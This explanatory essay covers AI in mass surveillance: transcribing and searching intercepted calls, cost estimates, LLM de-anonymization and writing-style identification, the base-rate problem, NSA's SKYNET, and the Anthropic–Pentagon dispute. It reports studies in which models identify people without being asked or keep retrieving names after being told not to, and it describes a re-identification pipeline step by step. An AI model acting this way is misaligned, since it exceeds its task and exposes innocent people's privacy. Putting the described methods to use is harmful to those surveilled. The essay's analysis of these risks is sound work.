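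Numbers and codes that people read aloud are also prone to transcription errors. In *VoiceCodeBench*, Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026) tested 19 systems on 1,482 exact values, such as identifiers and commands, in 300 workplace recordings. The best system recovered 92% of the values, but it got every important value right in only 69% of the recordings. A system's overall error rate barely predicted how well it did on this task.

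In the supplier's call, the software might mistake the name Cem for *cam*, the Turkish word for glass, which would fit a conversation about tiles. A search for Cem would then miss the call, but the question about customs would probably still find it, because the surrounding words convey the meaning. Transcription errors should therefore affect semantic search less than keyword search, except when the query is a name.

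Some transcription errors reverse a speaker's meaning or add meaning that was not there. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) examined recordings of thirteen young British men with Yorkshire and East Midlands accents, made with good microphones in quiet rooms. About 10% of the transcript was wrong, and most of the replaced words changed the meaning. The researchers could not make out 69 passages, but the software produced words for 57 of them. Nothing in the transcript would show an analyst that these words were guesses.

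### Finding the right record in a large collection

In *Beyond the Needle's Illusion*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how search gets worse as a collection grows. They wrote 483 questions with known source documents and hid those documents in collections of 64,000 to 326 million tokens. The collections included near misses, such as a document about the right subject but the wrong year. They scored searches by how much of the right material appeared in the top ten results.

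| Method | 64,000 tokens | 326 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 69% | 33% |
| Best embedding model | 93% | 68% |
| The same embedding model with re-ranking | 91% | 75% |

Questions that needed several documents were much harder. In the largest collection, the best embedding model put all the needed documents in the top ten 30% of the time, or 40% with re-ranking. Keyword search did so 3% of the time. An analyst trying to reconstruct a plan from scattered messages would face this problem.

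Embeddings do not always beat keyword search, though. *RARE* (2026) reports that they beat it by 28 percentage points on Wikipedia-style text, but by only 12 on legal documents and 8 on financial ones, where many passages resemble each other. Wang and colleagues found that keyword search did better on 511,959 documents from a fictional company, including emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts. It scored 50.5 on a 100-point scale for correct and complete answers, while embeddings scored 29.9.

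The difference probably comes from the questions. The questions in the company test contained exact names and terms, and the misleading documents were close in meaning but had the wrong version or date. Questions about a named person resemble those, while questions about a topic that people discuss in their own words are closer to the ones in Lin and colleagues' test. An agency would have both kinds of question, which is a good reason to run both searches.

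A search agent improves on either method. It is a language model that can call a search tool, read the results and search again with different words. For the supplier's call, it might start with the question about customs, find the name Cem in the results, search for that name, and then look for anything Cem sent in the following week.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 150 of their questions, using the full collection. Keyword search alone scored 54.8. An agent that could rewrite its keyword searches scored 69.4, using an average of six calls to the language model. An agent that browsed the files without a ranked index scored 36.9, so it still needed a good index. *SAG2* (2026) used a model's judgments to improve keyword search without embeddings. The right documents appeared in the top five results 13 to 16 percentage points more often, and the advantage held as the collection grew to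 the same half a million documents.

Searching one person's records is a much smaller task. Someone who spends half an hour a day on the phone produces about 2.2 million tokens of transcript in a year, at 200 tokens a minute. In Wang and colleagues' study, the agent with keyword search scored 90 on the smallest collection, which had 1.7 million tokens. Phone transcripts are messier than company documents, so the score on them would be lower. But the comparison suggests that AI is better at searching a known person's past, which is part of what Snowden warned about, than at finding an unknown person among millions.

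### Networks of names

Metadata shows who called whom. A language model can add people whom the callers only mention, such as Cem, and give some indication of how they are connected. Software can store these names and links as a network and follow it from one person to the next. Schneier suggests that an agency could uncover an organisation's structure by finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then finding everyone they pass the instructions to. *Follow the Entities* (2026) describes a commercial version, in which an agent uses a map of the names in a set of documents to answer questions whose evidence is scattered across them.

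Building such networks takes a lot of computation, and the results have been disappointing. Wang and colleagues projected that, of three methods that use a language model, the one needing the least computation would use 2.9 billion tokens to process their 600-million-token collection. The one needing the most would use 102 billion tokens and take about four years on a single copy of the model. The least demanding method scored 41, against 55 for keyword search, on 131,876 documents, the largest set it finished processing. The extracted names included malformed fragments, and that method discarded the words describing how two things were related.

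Ordinary name-recognition software could build a simpler network in about a day, but that network scored even lower. These tests involved answering questions about a company. Nobody has published a comparable test of whether extracted networks help an analyst map a criminal group, where the links matter more than the documents.

### AI search of released archives

Lawyers have published results from using AI to search large archives, and these are the best available evidence of how well AI search works on real documents. A company that is sued usually has to hand over every relevant document, and its lawyers may need to go through hundreds of thousands to find them. In 2026 the law firm Redgrave tested a tool built with a language model on 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid industry records released through lawsuits. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 relevant.

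The AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents (its recall), but only 29% of the documents it picked were relevant (its precision). It would have reduced the set to about 10,000 documents. An older process, in which machine-learning software chose documents and contract lawyers checked them, had 64% recall and 39% precision.

In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data and found this comparison unfair because the contract lawyers could reject what the older software picked, but nobody checked the AI tool's choices. If the lawyers had the final say in both cases, the older process found 64% and the AI tool 60%. If nobody checked either, the older software found 97%, but it had picked 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, so it barely narrowed the search. A simpler program that learned from 2,000 human decisions matched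 the AI tool and ran in eight seconds once the documents were prepared. Cormack and Grossman developed this program's method, so they have a stake in the result, but their analysis used Redgrave's own data.

People disagreed about relevance as well. The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert thought relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers had picked. The tool's 88% recall therefore means that it found 88% of the documents one expert thought relevant. Its recall would probably have been different if another expert had judged the documents.

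Computers were searching archives before today's language models existed. In a 2009 government-run competition, researchers searched 569,034 emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Systems that learned from human decisions found 69–87% of the relevant emails, and 67–88% of the emails they returned were relevant. The main advantage of a language model is that someone can describe what they want in plain English instead of making thousands of example decisions. That matters more to an agency with a new question every day than to a law firm with one case that lasts for years.

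The Enron emails remain a standard test because regulators published real people's inboxes. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested software that searched the relevant person's inbox for answers to 400 questions from EnronQA, a set researchers wrote about those emails. The study found that differences in how people phrase a request disrupt retrieval. An agent that can rephrase its own searches should overcome some of this.

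### What it costs to read every call

The trillion minutes of calls in the storage estimate come to 2 × 10¹⁴ tokens at 200 tokens a minute. Reading text with a small commercial language model costs about $0.10 per million tokens, so reading the whole store once would cost about $20 million, or one dollar per 50,000 minutes of conversation.

The first step is to transcribe the calls. Srivastav and colleagues list a model that transcribes 3,390 times faster than real time on one GPU, with an error rate of 6%. The store contains 16.7 billion hours of audio, so transcribing it would take about 4.9 million GPU-hours. The cost in the table is based on renting a GPU for $2 an hour and includes embeddings and a short written note on each call.

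| Step, for a trillion minutes | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing | 3,390 times real time, $2 per GPU-hour | $10 million |
| Creating embeddings | $0.02 per million tokens | $4 million |
| One reading by a small language model | $0.10 per million tokens | $20 million |
| A 50-token note on each three-minute call | $0.40 per million tokens written | $7 million |

The total is about $40 million, less than half a percent of the NSA's leaked 2013 budget. Covering a full year of Americans' mobile calls would cost at least twice as much.

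Better quality would cost more. The most accurate open model on the leaderboard transcribes audio at 525 times real time, which would raise the cost of transcription to about $63 million. OpenAI's older and widely used Whisper Large v3 would cost about $230 million. Reading everything with one of the strongest language models, at $5 per million tokens, would cost $1 billion. An agency that paid a commercial service half a cent a minute for transcription would spend $5 billion, so it would have a strong reason to run its own software.

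People could not do this work. Listening to a trillion minutes of calls at 2,000 working hours a year would take 8.3 million working years, or about 280 years for 30,000 people doing nothing else. Transcribing the calls would take even longer, because human transcription often takes four to ten times the length of the recording, as Harrington and colleagues note. AI has removed this human-labour limit, which Schneier describes, for a first pass through the data.

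Most searches would not require the language model to read the whole store, because the embeddings let the system pass it only the best matches. At $0.10 per million tokens, one of the agent searches in Wang and colleagues' test would cost about one cent. But if an official wants a model to check every call for a new kind of threat, and the earlier notes do not cover it, the model has to read the whole store again, which costs another $20 million.

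### What still limits the search

Computing capacity is a modest obstacle. A GPU that costs $2 an hour must process 20 million tokens an hour to read text for $0.10 per million tokens. At that speed, transcribing and reading a trillion minutes of calls would keep about 1,700 GPUs busy for a year, while the largest AI data centres have more than 100,000. However, an intelligence agency would need machines cleared for classified material, and the number it has is not public.

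Search accuracy is unknown for a trillion minutes, which is about 330,000 times the size of the largest collection in Wang and colleagues' study. In that study, the score for keyword search fell from 75 to 50 as the collection grew about 450-fold. Analysts could first narrow a search by date, place or phone number, which would help with a known suspect but much less with a question such as "who is planning an attack?"

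Someone also has to check the results. If the software flagged only one call in 10,000, a trillion minutes would still produce 100 million minutes of flagged calls, and listening to them would take about 830 working years. The work that limits an agency is now verifying calls rather than finding them, so it will be tempted to check less. Checking is also less reliable than it looks. Harrington and colleagues cite research showing that people who have seen a transcript tend to hear its words in the recording, even where the transcript is wrong.

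Careful speakers can defeat a search by meaning. If the supplier and the freight agent have agreed that "tiles" stands for something else, and talk only about tiles, the embedding of their call will look like those of other conversations about tiles. An analyst could still use the metadata to notice an odd pattern in when they call each other.

Access is still the hardest limit, because software can search only what an agency holds and can read. A poor transcript protects callers less than deletion or encryption does, because an agency that keeps the audio can transcribe it again when the software improves. If a general-purpose system transcribes half of a Hindi call incorrectly today, a model trained on the agency's own recordings may later make most of the call readable.

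## What AI can infer from the records, and how often it would be wrong

If a language model's summary of the Istanbul supplier's call includes "possible customs fraud", the model has inferred something he never said. An analyst can check his words by playing the recording, but checthe inference requires evidence from outside the call, such as the customs declaration or the boxes.

Researchers have measured how well software infers people's traits and identities. What someone will do next is much harder to test.

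### Traits that nobody stated

In 2016 Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University published a study of what phone metadata can reveal. Their app copied the logs of more than 800 volunteers, with over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2014), an early report on the project, describes a volunteer who spoke at length with cardiologists, received calls from a pharmacy and made short calls to the hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. The researchers inferred that this volunteer had a heart-rhythm disorder. They inferred that another volunteer, who had called a gun dealer and a rifle maker, probably owned an AR rifle.

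They also estimated that the NSA's contact searches could reach about 25,000 people in two steps from one phone. That works out to about 158 contacts per person if none of the contacts overlap.

The researchers called their dataset "small and unrepresentative" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016). The study shows that metadata can reveal an illness, but not how often it does. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* concludes that automated analysis is not harmless even when it is limited to metadata, because the software is good at finding patterns that expose sensitive content.

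Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested what language models could work out about people from their writing. They gave nine models 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and asked them to infer eight personal traits. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, and its first guess was right 85.5% of the time. It was right about sex 98% of the time, location 86% and income 63%. In the paper's illustration, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. After commercial software had removed the place names it could detect, GPT-4 still got the location right 55% of the time.

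The answers counted as correct in this study came from the researchers, who read the profiles and kept only the labels they felt quite certain about. The 85.5% figure therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers about people whose posts contained clues. Accuracy would be lower for people whose posts contained none. The more important result was that GPT-4 did the work for about a hundredth of what human readers would cost.

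### Why harmless records add up

A call to a pharmacy reveals almost nothing, because nearly everyone makes one. Several such records together can reveal a great deal, and the arithmetic is simple. Take the odds that a person has some condition, then multiply them by how much more common each clue is among people who have it:

odds afterwards = odds before × ratio for clue 1 × ratio for clue 2 × …

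The table applies this rule to the heart patient. The ratios are invented, as is the assumption that 2% of people have the disorder.

| Calls in the record | How much more common among people with the disorder | Chance that the caller has it |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| A pharmacy | 2 times | 4% |
| Also a cardiologist | 10 times | 29% |
| Also the device hotline | 200 times | 99% |

The final figure is too high because the rule assumes that the clues are independent, but people who see a cardiologist also call pharmacies more often. Also, a man who makes all three calls for his elderly father leaves the same record as a patient.

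Combined records can also identify the person they describe. Twenty-nine yes-or-no facts are enough to single out one person among 300 million if each fact halves the number of people who fit. Many everyday facts rule out far more than half. In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people and found that the places and times of four payments were enough to single out 90% of them.

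Agencies used to combine databases mainly by matching a shared identifier, such as a phone number. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that language models can also link records with no shared identifier, by comparing the substance and style of what people wrote. The essay cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of phone locations from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. A phone's presence in that dataset suggests its owner's religion, and the places it went can suggest much more. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court reasoned in June 2026 that even a short location history could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally.

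### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Re-identification, or identifying a person from records that do not name them, used to need specialists and tidy data. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated it for ordinary text in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. In their system, one model summarises what an account's posts reveal about its owner. The system then uses embeddings to find the most similar profiles in a large pool, much as in semantic search. A stronger model compares the leading candidates and either chooses one or gives no answer. Finally, the system gives each match a confidence score so that the user can discard weak ones.

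To create a test with known answers, researchers took Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages and removed the names and links. These users are probably easier to identify than people trying to hide, as the researchers acknowledge. In a separate test, an agent with web search cost $1 to $4 per person.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated two famous cases, one in which researchers matched anonymous Netflix ratings to named people and one in which journalists identified users from search logs that AOL released in 2006. For the AOL test, Ko and colleagues removed histories in which people had searched for their own names, then chose 40 in which the same places, jobs or interests came up repeatedly.

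In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated interviews based on the public details of 822 real people and had 15 model configurations try to identify each speaker.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, agent with web search | 338 Hacker News users | Named 67%; 10% of its answers were wrong |
| Lermen and colleagues, matching | 987 LinkedIn profiles against 89,000 accounts | Matched 45% at 99% precision; an older method matched 0.1% |
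| Ko and colleagues, Netflix | Two ratings, with errors added, against 1,000 users | GPT-5 matched 79%; an older method matched 56–60% |
| Ko and colleagues, AOL | 40 search histories | Named 10 people |
| Ko and colleagues, ChatGPT | 30 conversations with names removed | Named 1 person |
| Wen and Li | 822 interviews | The best five configurations named 47–48% |

The single success among the ChatGPT conversations suggests that most short records don't identify anyone. People become easier to identify as their records grow. In a test on film discussions, Lermen and colleagues matched 3% of the users whose two sets of posts had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more.

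Some people send chatbot questions through a relay service that hides their account. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether the AI company could still identify them. An attacker linked at least one conversation to its author for 50–75% of users in a collection of coding chats, but for only about 10% in a collection of general chats. These results allow a 10% false acceptance rate, meaning that the attacker accepts one in ten wrong matches. In a database of millions, that would produce a very large number of wrong links.

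### Recognising a writer's style

The journalist Kelsey Piper describes a simpler test in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. She pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's new model, with its memory switched off, and it named her. ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different, wrong writer. Claude also identified her from a school progress report, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and her college application essay from 15 years earlier.

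Other writers got similar results. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers repeated the test with part of his 2019 book. Because the book was published, it may have been in the model's training data. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) reports that Megan McArdle used the opening of an unpublished romance novel, and the model needed 1,441 words.

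All three have published a great deal under their own names. When Piper tried passages by friends who had not, Claude failed to identify them but often named other people in the same circle of friends. In an investigation, an error like that would cast suspicion on someone who knows the writer. When one of Piper's readers repeated her test, he at first got names from a list of favourite writers saved in his settings. An investigator who gives a model a list of suspects could bias its answer in the same way.

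Having no public writing protects people from a stranger with a chatbot, but it protects them less from an intelligence agency, which could compare an unsigned message with private emails it already holds under people's names.

### Masked names in intelligence reports

When US agencies circulate a report, they usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name must ask the agency that wrote the report, which considers the analyst's reasons and records its decision. Just Security points out that a language model could recover the name without such a request.

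Suppose one report describes USP1 as an Ohio tile importer who emailed a supplier in Istanbul in March, and a second mentions that USP1 attended a trade fair in Istanbul in May. An analyst asks a model to summarise both reports and add useful background. The model finds one Ohio tile importer on the fair's public guest list and puts her name in the summary. The analyst never searched for her name or requested unmasking, so a log of the analyst's instruction would contain only the request for a summary.

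Ko and colleagues found that models sometimes link records about the same person without being asked. They gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70–80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 0–25%. Telling Claude to protect privacy cut its rate from 77% to 7% and slightly reduced the quality of its work.

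Telling a model not to identify people controls its answer better than its search. When Wen and Li gave models this instruction, the models still retrieved the person's name in 37% of the cases where they withheld it. Cutting off web access would not prevent identification entirely either, since three models named 15–28% of the speakers from memory alone.

Masking works badly because names are only a small part of what identifies people. Wen and Li ran a standard name-removing tool on 143 interviews whose speakers at least one model had already identified, and at least one model could still name the speaker in 85% of them. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) tested a more careful method that adapts its edits to each text, after which attackers identified between zero and seven of 53 people. An agency could use that method on its reports, but they would lose some of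 the detail that makes them useful. Published tests have not used real intelligence reports, which may contain fewer personal details than a long interview.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a government wants to find 3,000 dangerous people in a population of 300 million. It has a test that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. The test catches 2,970 real targets. It also flags 0.1% of the other 299,997,000 people, or about 300,000. The chance that a flagged person is a real target, the test's precision, is

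2,970 / (2,970 + 300,000) ≈ 1%

The test is very accurate, but innocent people outnumber targets by 100,000 to one, so even with a tiny error rate it flags far more innocent people than targets. This is called the base-rate problem, after the base rate, which is the share of targets in the population.

If a second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it would wrongly flag 0.1% of the 300,000 innocent people, leaving about 300. The number of false flags grows quickly if the second test tends to repeat the first one's mistakes.

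| Checks | Real targets flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 2,970 | 300,000 | 1% |
| A second, independent test | 2,940 | 300 | 91% |
| A second test that repeats 1% of the false flags | 2,940 | 3,000 | 49% |
| A second test that repeats 10% of them | 2,940 | 30,000 | 9% |
| A second test that repeats half of them | 2,940 | 150,000 | 2% |

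Two similar language models are likely to make the same mistakes because they have learned from much of the same text and would read the same record, including any errors in its transcript. If one model mistakes a novelist's research on explosives for a plot, the other may well do so too. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. By contrast, when Piper reported wrong guesses from ChatGPT and Gemini side by side, they were all different. Nobody has published the rate of shared mistakes for surveillance, and the result depends almost entirely on it.

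Checking a suspicion against different evidence is better than having a different model review the same evidence. If the suspicion came from a phone call, for example, customs records can contradict it, but a second model's reading of the call probably won't.

To reach 90% precision with a single test, the government would need a false-flag rate of about one in 900,000. Proving that a test is this accurate would require trying it on millions of people known to be innocent. The same problem affects a calculation by Lermen and colleagues that their method could find 9% of matches at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match in the pool. That would require the method to wrongly match only about one account in a million. They tested it on just 5,000 accounts without a match, so the estimate effectively rests on seeing no wrong matches among them. A true error rate of three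 in 5,000 could produce the same result, and precision would then be below 2%.

The problem is smaller when the government tests a smaller population. If it applied the same test to 10,000 contacts of known smugglers, and 100 of them were smugglers themselves, it would flag 99 of the smugglers and about ten innocent people.

### SKYNET

The NSA faced this problem when it looked for couriers carrying messages for terrorist groups. In *SKYNET* (2012), a set of leaked slides, NSA analysts asked whether software could use a handful of known couriers' phones to find others that "behave similarly". They used metadata from about 55 million phone identifiers that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

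According to NSA slides, the analysts had only seven known couriers' phones to test with. They left out each one in turn, trained the software to tell the other six from 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and checked whether it could find the one left out. They assumed the random phones belonged to innocent people. When they let the software miss half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. The NSA said extra training data cut that to 0.008%.

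Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that a false alarm rate of 0.18% among 55 million people would produce about 99,000 false alarms. The better version of the program, with a rate of 0.008%, would produce 4,400. If 1,000 of those people were couriers, a number invented for illustration, the better version would find 500 of them, and about one in ten of the people it flagged would be a courier.

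Even these rates are uncertain. With seven couriers, finding one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The lower false-alarm rate corresponds to only eight phones in 100,000. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that the statistician Patrick Ball called the NSA's method "ridiculously optimistic" because of how it trained the software.

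An NSA presentation labelled the Al Jazeera reporter Ahmad Zaidan a member of a terrorist group, based on his trips to Peshawar and Lahore, according to an archive's description of the slides. A reporter who covers militants may travel much as their couriers do, so a method that looks for similar behaviour would tend to flag him.

The claim that SKYNET killed thousands is much weaker than the criticism of its statistics, because the claim assumes that a high score was enough to get someone killed. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* doubted this, although experts it consulted also found the training data inadequate. A second set of NSA slides lists "analytic triage" as a stage after automated analysis, which suggests that analysts reviewed the results.

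### Predictions that nobody can check

Re-identification has a right answer, and so does whether a man is a courier today. But a prediction that someone will carry out an attack often has no right answer, as Just Security argues. If a model flags a man who never attacks anyone, the model may have been wrong, or a police visit or a change of heart may have stopped him. If it fails to flag a woman who later carries out an attack, it may have missed a clue, or there may have been no clue to find.

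An agency can test a model on past data by hiding known attackers among other people, much as the NSA did with known couriers. But attackers are few, and the known ones may differ from those nobody caught. The agency also doesn't know how many real targets exist. If the population in the earlier example contained 300 real targets instead of 3,000, precision would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the agency couldn't tell from the list of flags. By investigating a random sample of flagged people, it could estimate how many are already doing something illegal, but not how many will become attackers.

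### Over-trust in the output

People usually provide the second check, but they can repeat a machine's mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough scrutiny. In a 2012 review of studies of medical decision software, Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice raised clinicians' risk of a wrong decision by 26%. A Just Security article predicts that intelligence analysts will have the same weakness, made worse by incentives, because an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one. If reviewers approved one false flag in ten, 30,000 of the 300,000 innocent people would remain flagged, not 300.

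Language models can express high confidence in wrong answers, which makes their output harder to scrutinize. Just Security cites a study of five models that overestimated their chance of being right by 20% to 60%. Newer evidence is more mixed. Six of the configurations that Wen and Li tested gave useful confidence ratings, with 89–97% of their high-confidence identifications correct. But only 44% of the identifications that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated "High" were correct. Without web search, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "Very High" answers fell from 99% to 55%. An agency would have to measure how well confidence matches accuracy for each model and each kind of data, and repeat the test whenever either changed.

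Asking a model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem. The Argument reports that Claude often gave nonsensical reasons for naming Piper, even though the name was right. In Wen and Li's study, several models noticed false details that the researchers had planted, but treated them as transcription errors and kept their original suspect.

Linking each claim to its source helps readers check what people said more than what the AI inferred. With a link to the supplier's call, a reader can confirm that he mentioned small boxes but cannot tell what was in them.

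### Ranking leads for people to check

The usual reply is that AI need only rank leads, leaving people to decide. This argument is strong but incomplete. The test in the example narrowed 300 million people to 303,000 and missed only 30 of the 3,000 targets. At an hour per person, 150 staff could review the whole list in a year. SKYNET also did better at ranking than at detection. According to the NSA, SKYNET's 100 top-ranked phones included 46 times as many phones the agency was already targeting as 100 random picks would. But this measures agreement with analysts' existing suspicions, which could be wrong.

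Ranking works best when the starting group is small, the question concerns something that has already happened, and the reviewer has evidence the software did not use. For example, a customs officer with ten suspect shipments can open the boxes. Ranking also works for re-identification when the person or a document can confirm the match.

Ranking people for human review works much less well for predictions about a whole population. The reviewer often has only the records that the software has already read, and an hour is not enough to rule out a plan that may exist only in someone's head. Ranking also fails as a safeguard if a high score has consequences, such as a place on a watchlist, before anyone checks it. Even careful checking would invade people's privacy, because staff would have to open the private records of 300,000 innocent people to clear them.

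## What agencies are known to do with AI, and what AI companies allow

US and British intelligence agencies have confirmed that their staff use language models, mostly to summarise text and find material. They have published almost nothing about which stored communications the models can read. The table sorts the main examples by the strength of the evidence.

| Use of AI | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
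| CIA tool that summarises public and commercial information | Officials speaking on the record | Confirmed |
| FBI software that ranks tips from the public and turns speech into text | Justice Department inventory and FBI website | Confirmed |
| Claude at US intelligence and defence agencies since 2024 | Undisputed in a federal court case | Confirmed |
| Automated NSA and CIA tools for Section 702 data | Declassified court opinions | Confirmed, with the details blacked out |
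| NSA use of Anthropic's Mythos model | News reports cited by a federal judge | Reported |
| Israeli military storage and analysis of Palestinians' phone calls | Leaked files and interviews, partly confirmed by Microsoft | Reported |
| A language model reading every message in an NSA store | The low cost and the available technology | Inferred |

### What US agencies have said

William Burns and Richard Moore, then heads of the CIA and its British counterpart MI6, wrote in the *Financial Times* in September 2024 that their services were using generative AI, including to write summaries and find key information in large amounts of data. The best-described tool is the CIA's Osiris. According to the Associated Press, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it by May 2024. It wrote summaries with notes on their sources and answered follow-up questions. Osiris ran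 on unclassified material that was public or commercially available, so its confirmed use did not include intercepted messages.

General Timothy Haugh, then the NSA's director, said in a 2024 conference speech that more than 7,000 of the agency's analysts were using generative AI tools, according to press reports. The number does not show whether they used the tools on intercepted communications or on office paperwork.

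The FBI's website lists speech-to-text software and software that identifies the language a person is speaking. The Justice Department's inventory also lists a system that scores tips from the public so that staff read the most urgent ones first. People chose to send these tips to the FBI, so scoring them is much less intrusive than scoring private messages.

A 2020 executive order told agencies to publish these inventories of their AI uses, but it exempted intelligence agencies and classified systems. The Justice Department's list grew from 15 entries in 2023 to more than 200 in 2024, but it doesn't cover the FBI's intelligence work, and the NSA and CIA publish no list. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 told national security agencies to keep inventories of their riskiest uses but didn't require them to publish the results. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the NSA that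 year to obtain internal studies and plans on AI. The public still doesn't know which databases the models can read, how often analysts use them on Americans' messages, or how often the models are wrong.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists facts that neither side disputed in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive lists intelligence analysis among the tasks for which agencies were already using Claude.

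Section 702 data is foreign intelligence, so these terms would have let an analyst give Claude the Ohio woman's email to her supplier in Istanbul. No public document shows that anyone has given Claude a message like hers, or that a model reads through a whole store without being asked a question. The low cost of reading everything, calculated earlier, makes this possible but is not evidence that it happens.

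According to news reports, the NSA began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. Anthropic had offered the model to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity, so the NSA's use may have nothing to do with reading messages.

### Israel and China

The clearest reported case of a government storing a population's calls and applying AI to them is Israel's. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and the magazine +972 reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their sources described a goal of "a million calls an hour". In September Microsoft said its review had found evidence for parts of the reporting, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

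The same outlets had reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 was training a language model on about 100 billion words of Arabic, much of it from intercepted conversations. A former officer had spoken publicly about gathering the data. The reporters could not establish whether the unit had begun using the model.

The best documents on Chinese agencies' use of AI are prompts typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a user apparently linked to a Chinese government body had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. The prompts are good evidence that somebody wanted to build such a system, but only weak evidence that it exists.

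### Britain's lighter rules for some bulk datasets

Britain changed its law partly so that its agencies could train AI. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an agency needed a warrant from a minister to keep a bulk personal dataset, and the warrant had to be approved by a judicial commissioner, a senior judge who reviews surveillance warrants. The agencies complained that this applied even to datasets anyone could download. In 2023 *The Guardian* reported that GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 wanted looser rules because the existing ones made it hard to train AI models. Lord Anderson, a lawyer who reviewed the proposals for the government that year, supported a lighter procedure for less sensitive material.

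The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 created a procedure for datasets in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy. The agency's head or a deputy, rather than a minister, authorises the dataset. A judicial commissioner must approve either the individual dataset or a whole category, and once a category is approved, the agency can add datasets to it without asking the commissioner again. The Act lists factors for deciding whether a dataset qualifies, such as whether the people concerned made the data public themselves and how widely it is already known.

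News articles and official records fit this description easily. Public social media posts are harder to classify, because someone who posts a comment for a few friends may not expect an intelligence agency to store it with millions of others. Language models make the category more sensitive than it looks, because they are good at identifying people from scattered, harmless details.

The new procedure does not cover intercepted calls and emails, so an agency cannot use it to train a model on them. But the agency could train a model on public text under the lighter rules, then use that model to read intercepted messages under the older, stricter rules.

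### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for the public but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

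Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, argued over draft wording by email starting in December. One of Anthropic's reasons was technical. It thought a model used for domestic surveillance could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The experiments in which models identified people without being asked give this concern some support.

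On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the label implied that Claude was a danger and using the Act implied that it was essential.

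According to an Anthropic spokesperson quoted by Fortune, the Pentagon's last offer included legal wording that would let officials ignore the safeguards "at will". Fortune also reported that the Pentagon had publicly denied intending to conduct mass surveillance.

On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on 3 March, and the next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

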